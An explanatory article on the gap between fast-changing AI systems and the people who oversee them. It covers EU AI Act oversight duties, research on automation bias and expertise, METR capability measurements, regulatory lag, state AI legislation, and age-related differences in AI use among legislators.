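# The age and skill gap between AI systems and the people meant to oversee them

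## What does overseeing an AI system require of a person?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor AI systems, question their output, and correct or stop them when they go wrong. Laws and official guidance in many countries now call for it. Overseers include a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, a caseworker looking at a risk score, an auditor going through a developer's test records, and a legislator drafting rules for that developer. Each is an overseer because they have both the duty and the power to monitor, question, correct or stop an AI system or its maker.

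A good part of overseeing an AI system has little to do with knowing how AI works. This bears on a common worry, often put in terms of age, that elderly lawmakers and judges, or mid-career doctors, cannot supervise a technology they do not understand. Many overseers trained before the systems they supervise existed, and the systems keep changing, but whether these overseers can do the job depends on what supervision requires.

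*AI enters the exam room*, published in Scientific American in February 2026, includes an account from Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, an elderly woman had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that staff need to treat early. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove the extra fluid, so it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse, relying on the alert, repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

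This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case. *Incident 1374*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the alert only as "purportedly" AI-generated. The case does not mean that nurses should routinely overrule sepsis alerts, since ignoring a good alert can also kill a patient. An earlier article in Scientific American covered TREWS, a different sepsis system that gives staff a list of reasons for each warning and that researchers in 2022 linked to fewer deaths.

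Hart relied on his knowledge of kidneys and fluid. Nothing in his account suggests that he knew how the sepsis model worked, and he did not need to. But he did need standing, because his colleagues took his objection as defiance until someone with the authority to change the order agreed with him.

Hart was doing operational oversight, which means checking a system's individual outputs in use. Other people had chosen the software and tied its alerts to a protocol. Judging those choices is part of institutional oversight, which means making rules for AI systems and their makers, inspecting them, or settling disputes about them. Institutional oversight is limited in American hospitals. Scientific American reported that AI tools, unlike drugs, have no single gatekeeper, and that hospitals often have to validate them on their own. Hart could not have measured the model's error rate from the bedside,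 and a statistician who could measure it would probably have missed the catheter, so the two jobs call for different people.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets out what an operational overseer must be able to do. The duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Lawmakers changed when these duties take effect in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system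 and suspend it if there is reason to think it is dangerous.

The Act does not sort its five demands by what they draw on. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Demand in Article 14(4) | Knowledge of AI | Knowledge of the field | Authority and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits; watch for anomalies | Yes, mostly about this one product: how often it errs, and on whom | Yes, to recognise an odd result | Time to watch |
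| Stay aware of automation bias | Little | Little | Time to look at other evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | Some: what a score or probability means | Yes: what it means for this case | Some time |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Little | Yes, to know when | Authority above all |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | Some: what happens once it stops | Some | Authority, and a control that works |

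Only the top row leans hard on knowledge of AI. A nurse can grasp that a sepsis model does badly on dialysis patients without knowing how a neural network learns, provided somebody has tested for it and told her. It helps to keep two things apart here. Fluency is a working technical command of how AI systems are built, tested and used. Competence to oversee is the ability to detect when a system is wrong or unsafe and to act on it. The Act asks for competence, and fluency is one way of getting part of it. (A separate duty, in Article 4, concerns AI literacy, the general knowledge a person needs to use AI sensibly and recognise its limits.)

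Automation bias, in the second row, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. The Act's wording is looser and covers any automatic reliance or over-reliance on output. Psychologists stress that the person stops checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which the machine's answer serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow bad advice despite contrary evidence. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, which is a weak remedy, since a person can know about a bias and still have it.

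The legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together* that the Act also lacks rules on how long oversight should last and how the organisation around the overseer should work. They list lack of time among the standard objections to human oversight, along with over-reliance and lack of knowledge.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Most legislators and judges will never build an AI system. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish two kinds of expertise, which helps in working out how much this matters. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work with the people who do it, well enough to follow and question their arguments, without being able to do it oneself.

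Collins coined the term after years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish argued that his team had already reduced the noise far enough on a 40-metre prototype, and that the greater length of the full-size detectors would provide the rest of the improvement they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a set-up that the full-size detectors would need in order to have enough light, and it had not. When asked whether some noise could depend on the set-up, Barish answered "Of course", but he held that such noise meant tedious engineering and was not a fundamental obstacle.

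Collins could not have built the machine, but he found an untested assumption in the plan for it. A legislator questioning an AI company, or a judge questioning an expert witness, would want a similar ability.

Interactional expertise is hard to acquire. Collins once passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers, but only after nearly a decade of immersion, and the test excluded mathematical questions. In the argument with Barish, some of his expertise was borrowed, because he was also relaying the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist. Collins and Evans warn against a "lite" version of the idea, in which people claim the expertise without having earned it, and they note that a clear explanation of a science can leave readers with a false feeling of understanding it. They also suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that interactional expertise fades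 without regular contact with practitioners. If they are right, it should go out of date fastest in a field that changes quickly, and a legislator's AI briefing from three years ago may now be of little use.

A reviewer in Physics World disputed that talk is enough, arguing that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass for an insider, because doing any physics teaches things about instruments and data that conversation does not. In AI, this objection seems to apply more to some overseers than to others. An auditor who has to run tests on a model should have run tests before, while a legislator holding a hearing mainly needs to ask good questions and recognise a bad answer.

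Operational overseers like Hart need a different mix of contributory expertise in their own field and enough interactional expertise in AI to understand what the vendor tells them. Even then, they may miss errors, because people who could find an error do not always look for it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) distinguishes "hands-off" experts from hands-off novices and concludes that the two may need different support. It recommends that designers have the AI deliver work in smaller increments with mandatory check-ins, and never assume that the human will audit the output.

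### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks governments have written human oversight into law without checking that humans can do it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that an overseer must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and not depend on it.

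Green compared each of these with the research on how people behave. People in most high-stakes settings are already free to disagree with the algorithm, but they tend to use that freedom badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias, which undermines independence, persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. Police in London who were using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. There are exceptions, such as a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Green reports that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

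Green's deeper argument, which doesn't depend on any one study, is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He holds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is the most contestable step in his argument. If it were always true, oversight would become hopeless as systems improved, and they have improved enormously since 2021. But Hart had no trouble judging the sepsis alert, because he could see the patient. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data that the clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Green's argument is strongest where the overseer has only the file that the system has already processed.

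Green also objects on political grounds that a human in the loop makes bad systems seem acceptable and gives their buyers someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a wrong facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green would move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons, provide evidence that any human check on the algorithm works, and win public approval.

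The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that watches over data protection in the EU's own institutions, came to a similar diagnosis by way of cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions. Two concern the technology:

- that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for
- that it will hand control to a human when it meets anything else

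Seven concern people and machines together:

- that automation leaves human judgment unaffected
- that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it
- that operators have the authority to decide
- that a human and a machine combined work better
- that operators have adequate means to override
- that transparency and explanations improve oversight
- that oversight can make up for a system's defects

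The remaining three concern the operators themselves:

- that they know what to do
- that they are able to do it
- that they have intentions that fit the role

Few of the twelve are about knowledge. Advisers in Polish job centres had the formal power to overrule a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many staff approved the notices with little scrutiny. The EDPS also cites experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending showed no preference for a fair system's recommendations over an unfair one's and tended to put their company's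 interests first. There was a clear skill gap in the Basque Country, where judges and police reportedly lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of severe partner violence. Because the EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failure, they show how oversight fails but not how often.

### Oversight under stated conditions

Researchers who defend human oversight accept most of this, but reply that oversight can work under certain conditions. According to Sterz and colleagues, the overseer needs the power to change the system's behavior or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Their knowledge can be imperfect, as long as they can see the risk and an action that would avert it. To have enough power, someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing software that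 ranks university applicants may need only the ability to disregard its rankings and report the problem.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into questions an organisation can ask itself. The monitoring questions are whether the right information is available, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. The intervention questions are whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether a workable action exists in the circumstances. Hart had the information, noticed it, read it correctly and was willing to refuse. The right treatment still depended on a doctor happening to be within earshot, and a safeguard should not rely on chance.

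They also divide oversight among several people. In their example, a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist corrects individual patients' reports, while a safety officer or developer checks results over days or weeks for signs that the model is drifting. A compliance officer can order retraining. The radiologist doesn't have to know data science, nor does the developer need clinical experience, as long as each tells the other what they need to know.

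Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. That is a useful finding about planning, but the exercise did not measure whether harm fell, which is their own test of effective oversight. They concede that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. Green allows that better design could help, for instance by making people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof, and Green seems right about that because a list of conditions does not show that a given hospital or agency meets them. Whoever wants to rely on an overseer ought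 to check that the conditions are met.

### Four explanations for a gap

When overseers fall short, the remedy depends on the cause. Four candidates come up again and again, and they predict different things.

1. Age or cohort. People may find new tools harder to learn as they get older, which would be an effect of ageing. Or they may have trained before the tools existed, which is a cohort effect, a difference that comes from when people were born and trained. An ageing effect should show up in the same people as the years pass, while a cohort effect stays with a generation.
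2. Lack of exposure. Some overseers have simply had little contact with AI systems or the people who build them. If this is the cause, the difference between old and young should shrink once both have had the same contact, and a thirty-year-old who has never used a system should do about as badly as a seventy-year-old who hasn't.
3. Loss of practice, or deskilling. A person once had the skill, and a machine now does the work that kept it up. Researchers can look for this by taking the machine away and comparing people's performance with what it was before they had it.
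4. Lack of staff or time. The overseer knows what to do and cannot get to it. More hours or more colleagues should then improve results without anybody learning anything new.

To address the last of these, UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, began sending sepsis alerts to a remote centre instead of to the nurses and doctors at the bedside, The Colorado Sun reported. Intensive-care nurses at the centre can open a patient's chart or look into the room by camera. Each nurse watches as many as 500 patients, so the arrangement eases the shortage of attention but also moves some of it to the centre.

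These causes can overlap in one workplace. The Polish advisers were short of both training and time, and an evaluation that recorded only how seldom they overrode the program could not have distinguished between the two. It also would not have identified the advisers whose managers had forbidden overrides. Their problem is not on any of the four lines above, and no AI course would have fixed it.

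## How fast does AI change compared with laws, training and careers?

All four explanations for a gap assume that overseers must keep up with changes in AI. How hard this is depends on how fast AI improves and on how often overseers receive training, pass laws or leave office.

The most quoted measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled professionals on many of the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a person. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the figure measures how hard the tasks are rather than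 how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at under four minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at a little over five hours. The horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days among models since 2023 and every 89 days among models since 2024. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure and no range for the 89-day figure, so 131 days, a bit over four months, seems the safest to use for recent models.

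New models arrive more often than that. METR added newly tested models to its chart on 14 dates between April 2025 and May 2026, about once a month, though not all were the most capable available at the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

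Here are those figures beside the clocks that overseers live by:

| Clock | Length |
|---|---|
| Additions to METR's chart, April 2025 to May 2026 | About 1 month apart |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months |
| Doubling of the 50% time horizon, models since 2023 | 131 days |
| Continuing-education cycle for an experienced New York lawyer | 2 years |
| Revalidation cycle for a British doctor | 5 years |
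| EU AI Act, from proposal to its main high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months |
| American medical school and residency | 7 to 11 years |
| Average service in Congress when the current one opened in 2025 | About 9 years (House), 11 years (Senate) |
| Term of an American federal judge | Life |

AI changes over months, while laws, training and careers change over years. Being young doesn't help much with this gap. For a new doctor who started at an American medical school in 2019 and finished a three-year residency in 2026, ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those seven years. A long career is a problem only if people stop learning or if what they learned at the start no longer helps.

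### What a delay costs

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in technology and when a rule that addresses it takes effect. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of six months and a lag of three years, the measure doubles six times, which is growth by a factor of 64.

The same calculation applies to the European Union's decision in July 2026 to postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Over that period, METR's 196-day doubling time gives a factor of about 6, the 131-day figure gives 13, and the 89-day figure gives 44. Because the result varies so much with the choice of starting year, it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

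It is also unclear what growth in the time horizon represents. A horizon 64 times longer does not make a system 64 times more capable or 64 times harder to oversee. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them thirty. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

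METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a program must be able to score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff hand to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

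The doubling time has held up better than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times, however, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Growth on this kind of task is fast, but most overseers supervise other kinds, so a radiologist or a benefits officer cannot work out from METR's chart how much their own software has changed.

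### How quickly training goes stale

A second formula deals with the overseer's side. Suppose that half of what a person learns about AI stops being correct or useful after a time *h*, the half-life. After *t* years, a share of 2^(−t/h) is still current. If the person takes a course every *T* years that brings them fully up to date, then their average currency between courses is

h(1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (T ln 2).

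If knowledge has a half-life of one year and people take a course every two years, on average about 54 percent of what they learned is still good. That share falls to a quarter just before the next course. An annual course would raise the average to 72 percent, and a five-year cycle would lower it to 28 percent.

These are illustrations too, because nobody has measured the half-life of knowledge about AI. The formula leaves out what people learn at work between courses, and it assumes a perfect course, although the teacher may also be out of date. It also treats outdated knowledge as missing, when it can be worse than having none. Someone who learned in 2023 that language models are hopeless at mathematics, and still believes it, will check the wrong things and may do worse than a colleague who is aware of knowing nothing about them.

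The half-life of an overseer's knowledge matters more than how often they take courses. If the half-life were ten years, a course every two years would keep them 93 percent current on average, and there would be little to worry about. So it matters a great deal which knowledge an overseer needs, since some kinds go out of date faster than others.

### Knowledge that lasts

Much of the knowledge that overseers use lasts a long time. The nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient used knowledge of kidneys that new software has not changed. A judge who asks whether a party had a fair chance to answer the evidence against them applies a principle centuries older than computers.

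Statistics is a good example of training that stays useful as AI changes, because it applies directly to AI. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 patients on a ward have sepsis, and an alert catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. For every 1,000 patients, it will flag 16 who have sepsis and 98 who do not, so only about one alert in seven is right. A nurse who learned this reasoning in 1990 can apply it to next year's model if someone supplies the new figures.

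Knowledge about a particular product, such as how often it errs and on which patients, can become outdated overnight when the vendor releases an update. Rules of thumb about what AI cannot do also become outdated, as do tricks for spotting its work, such as counting the fingers in a picture.

Suppose a fifth of what a clinician needs to know has a half-life of one year and the rest has a half-life of ten. With a course every two years, the clinician's knowledge is about 86 percent current on average. That figure is only illustrative, because the shares are invented, and the missing part may be what the clinician needs on the day. But the pattern is plausible, and an overseer in this position needs someone to tell them promptly what has changed in the one or two systems they supervise, rather than retraining as an engineer every two years.

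The latest tests suggest that judgment is also where AI is weakest. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the objection, but they describe the models of late 2026 and could go out of date.

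The objection is weaker for institutional overseers. Even a legislator with a good grasp of constitutional law needs to know roughly what current models can do to decide which ones a safety law should cover.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The tendency of law to fall behind technology is known as the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that many legal frameworks assume that society and technology stay the same, so they fit the world as it was when they were written. He also argued that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to adjust while technology has sped up.

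David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, had argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to control early in its life, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify the control. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. A British royal commission in the early years of motoring thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Its members could see the dust, but they had no way of foreseeing the other problems with enough confidence to act on them.

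Faster legislatures would ease Marchant's problem, that law changes more slowly than technology, but not Collingridge's, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. They could even make the second problem worse by fixing rules in place before the serious harms are known. Expert knowledge helps with both, but only up to a point, because experts also failed to foresee much of what AI has done. Collingridge concluded that people who must decide without knowing the effects should choose options they can easily reverse. Sunset clauses and other rules with a built-in review follow the same reasoning.

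AI illustrates both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with a scheme that sorted systems by the risk of their use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was hard to fit into that scheme because the same system can write a poem or screen a job applicant. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that Parliament and the member states made to the proposal. If they had passed the law in 2022, it would not have included that chapter. Meanwhile, the technology was becoming harder to remove. By early 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, up from 500 million a year before.

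### Where the AI Act's time went

The main high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, about 79 months after the law was proposed in April 2021. Just over half of that lag came after lawmakers had agreed on a text. Negotiating and passing the law took the first 39 months, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The next 24 months were a planned transition for companies and national authorities to prepare, and the delay added the last 16. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the duties start later, on 2 August 2028.

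The delay took eight months to become law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates the member states' final vote to 29 June 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. The comparison with 39 months is not quite fair, because moving a date is easier than writing a law, but it does show that European institutions can act fast when enough of them want the same thing.

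The law responds to a change in AI in at least four stages: someone notices the change, lawmakers agree to act, someone drafts rules precise enough to follow, and an authority enforces them. Ignorance could delay any of these stages, but so could other things.

Even specialists find it hard to track how fast AI is changing. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. Running one evaluation typically takes a week or two, and METR doesn't test every notable model. In autumn 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It found capabilities there advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).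 But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR's staff saw that evidence, but a legislator reading the published version can't, however much they know about AI.

When lawmakers try to agree on AI laws, politics explains more of the delay than ignorance does. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, and withdrew it in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that no successor is planned. Supporters of delaying the AI Act cited simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock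 and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gave itself more time. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy professor Philip Haynes attributes the changes to a growing political debate about how to balance innovation, business and public protection. These people disagree about what the law should do, and technical training would not resolve that disagreement.

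News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, despite warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A draft federal rule on machine-generated evidence has also stalled.

A shortage of knowledge seems to do the most damage when rules are being drafted. The AI Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards, and the Commission's practical argument for the delay was that those standards were late. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still a draft in July, when the delay became law, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Few people understand both the systems and the law well enough to write such documents. But late standards are also convenient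 for anyone who wants the duties to start later, so a lack of experts probably doesn't explain the whole 16-month delay.

Enforcement makes technical skill necessary again, as Bauer explains. The Act requires that a human be able to override a system, but an inspector cannot observe that ability directly. The inspector has to rely on paperwork showing that the company assigned and trained someone, which is weak evidence that the person can do it. Enforcement can also be delayed for political reasons. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in high-risk decisions such as hiring and insurance. Its governor, Jared Polis, then asked legislators to rework it so that it would not hold back new technology. In a 2025 special session, they failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed enforcement to 30 June 2026.

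### More than a thousand state bills

American state legislators have introduced many AI bills, which suggests they are not too baffled by AI to act. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, cites a count of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 136 became law. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, put the number introduced in 2026 at 1,200 by the spring. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, count roughly 100 new laws in 38 states for 2025. The counts differ partly because "AI-related" is hard to define.

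State legislators have noticed AI, and they can legislate within a year. But introducing a bill takes little knowledge, and the totals exaggerate how much legislators have done to oversee AI. Only 26 of the 136 laws from 2025 directly regulated AI companies. Hayden found that 33 of the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 had rules specific to companies that build or use AI, and those 33 came from 12 states. Many of the others set aside money, governed the state's own use of AI or dealt with a single harm such as deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people).

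The dispute over these laws is mostly about who gets to make them. The Trump administration wants a federal standard that would override state rules, and argues that the fifty states are all regulating differently. Two attempts to pass an override in Congress had failed by spring 2026. Hayden, who wants any override to be narrow, says technology lobbyists have pushed for the broadest version they could get. He is an advocate in this dispute, but his count undercuts the claim that 1,200 bills amount to 1,200 rules.

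The topics states chose to regulate may be better evidence of lawmakers' knowledge than the number of laws they passed. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that states began by regulating their own agencies, then moved to areas where harm is easy to see and the law is easy to enforce, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes. Texas considered 41 bills across the five most common topics and enacted more than a quarter of them, including five on child safety and biometrics. New York considered 76 and passed relatively few; it favored transparency rules and audits more than Texas did.

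This may mean that legislators avoid what they do not understand, or it may be good sense. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa argue that comprehensive AI codes are brittle and quickly become obsolete. A ban on sexual deepfakes does not depend on which model made the picture, so laws like that will still apply after many generations of AI. But they leave the most capable systems largely unregulated. If a legislature waits to regulate those systems until the harm is easy to see, it runs into the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the technology is hard to change.

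## Does age explain who understands AI?

Legislatures have left the most capable AI systems largely unregulated, and a popular explanation is that legislators are too old to understand them. Legislators are certainly older than the people they represent. When the current US Congress opened in January 2025, the median age was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress*. The median age of all Americans is 39.1, according to the Census Bureau. Elections lower the age of Congress only a little, since new representatives average 50 and new senators 55, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress*. In Penn State News' *What does an aging Congress mean for a much younger nation?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger called the previous Congress, which was about as old, the second-oldest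 legislature in the world after Cambodia's.

Judges are in the same range. *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of U.S. State Supreme Courts* (Ash and MacLeod, 2022) found that the median working judge on those courts was 61 between 1947 and 1994. Doctors' ages vary more. Nearly a third of licensed American doctors were over 60 in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of the Vulnerable Physician Workforce in the United States*. The 1,019 Japanese doctors in *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan* averaged 56, about five years older than their adult patients. British doctors averaged 42 in the somewhat older data of *Engagement, not personal characteristics, was associated with the seriousness of regulatory adjudication*.

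Older people also use AI less. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The last row below is calculated from Pew's figures.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot, 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them for work, 2026 (employed people only) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
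| Very or extremely confident in using them, 2026 (everyone) | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| Very or extremely confident, 2026 (chatbot users only) | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |

The youngest adults are five times as likely as the oldest to feel confident with chatbots, but less than twice as likely when only chatbot users are compared. Most of the confidence gap therefore exists because fewer older adults have tried a chatbot. At work, where most oversight happens, people in their thirties and forties use AI as much as people in their twenties.

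### Ageing, generation or exposure

A single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a generation. When everyone answers in the same year, people of the same age also belong to the same generation, so both explanations fit the answers equally well.

Two Pew surveys, from 2024 and 2026, help a little. The share of Americans over 65 who use chatbots nearly doubled between them. Most of the people in that group in 2026 were already over 65 in 2024, so neither ageing nor generation can explain the rise. It must have come from something that changed around them, such as the products themselves or how often people came across them. Pew also changed the question slightly, which may account for some of the rise. Each age group in 2026 used chatbots about as much as the next younger group had in 2024, or a little more. On this measure, older Americans are about two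 years behind people fifteen or twenty years younger.

But the difference between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 percentage points in both years. More exposure for everybody has not closed the gap yet, and how often people use chatbots doesn't measure how well they understand them.

Young and old people seldom have the same exposure to AI, which complicates studies of skill. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of the 56 younger participants had used a language model, but only 9 of the 74 older ones had. With so few experienced older people, a difference between the two groups could come from age, experience or both.

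*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) found that older participants were worse at telling AI-made portraits from photographs. Differences in people's reported exposure to AI, their confidence and their attitude to AI statistically explained part of the decline, but a substantial direct link with age remained. After allowing for all three, a person one standard deviation older scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower.

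This is evidence that exposure doesn't explain everything, but the remaining decline could reflect ageing, generational differences, or exposure that people misreported. The decline was steeper on phones than on computers, possibly because of eyesight and small screens. Spotting a fake face is also a very different task from judging whether a hospital should buy a sepsis model.

### Politicians who don't use AI

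*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, Axios, September 2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they rarely or never used AI. Several held senior posts. Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." James Risch, 83, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Rosa DeLauro, 83, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, do not use it personally. Maxine Waters, 88, could not remember whether she had.

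Some older politicians use or study AI more than some younger ones. John Hickenlooper, a 74-year-old senator, told Axios he uses AI "for everything". Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day. Don Beyer, 76, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning. Andy Beshear, the 48-year-old governor of Kentucky, avoids AI apart from the summaries in his search results, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

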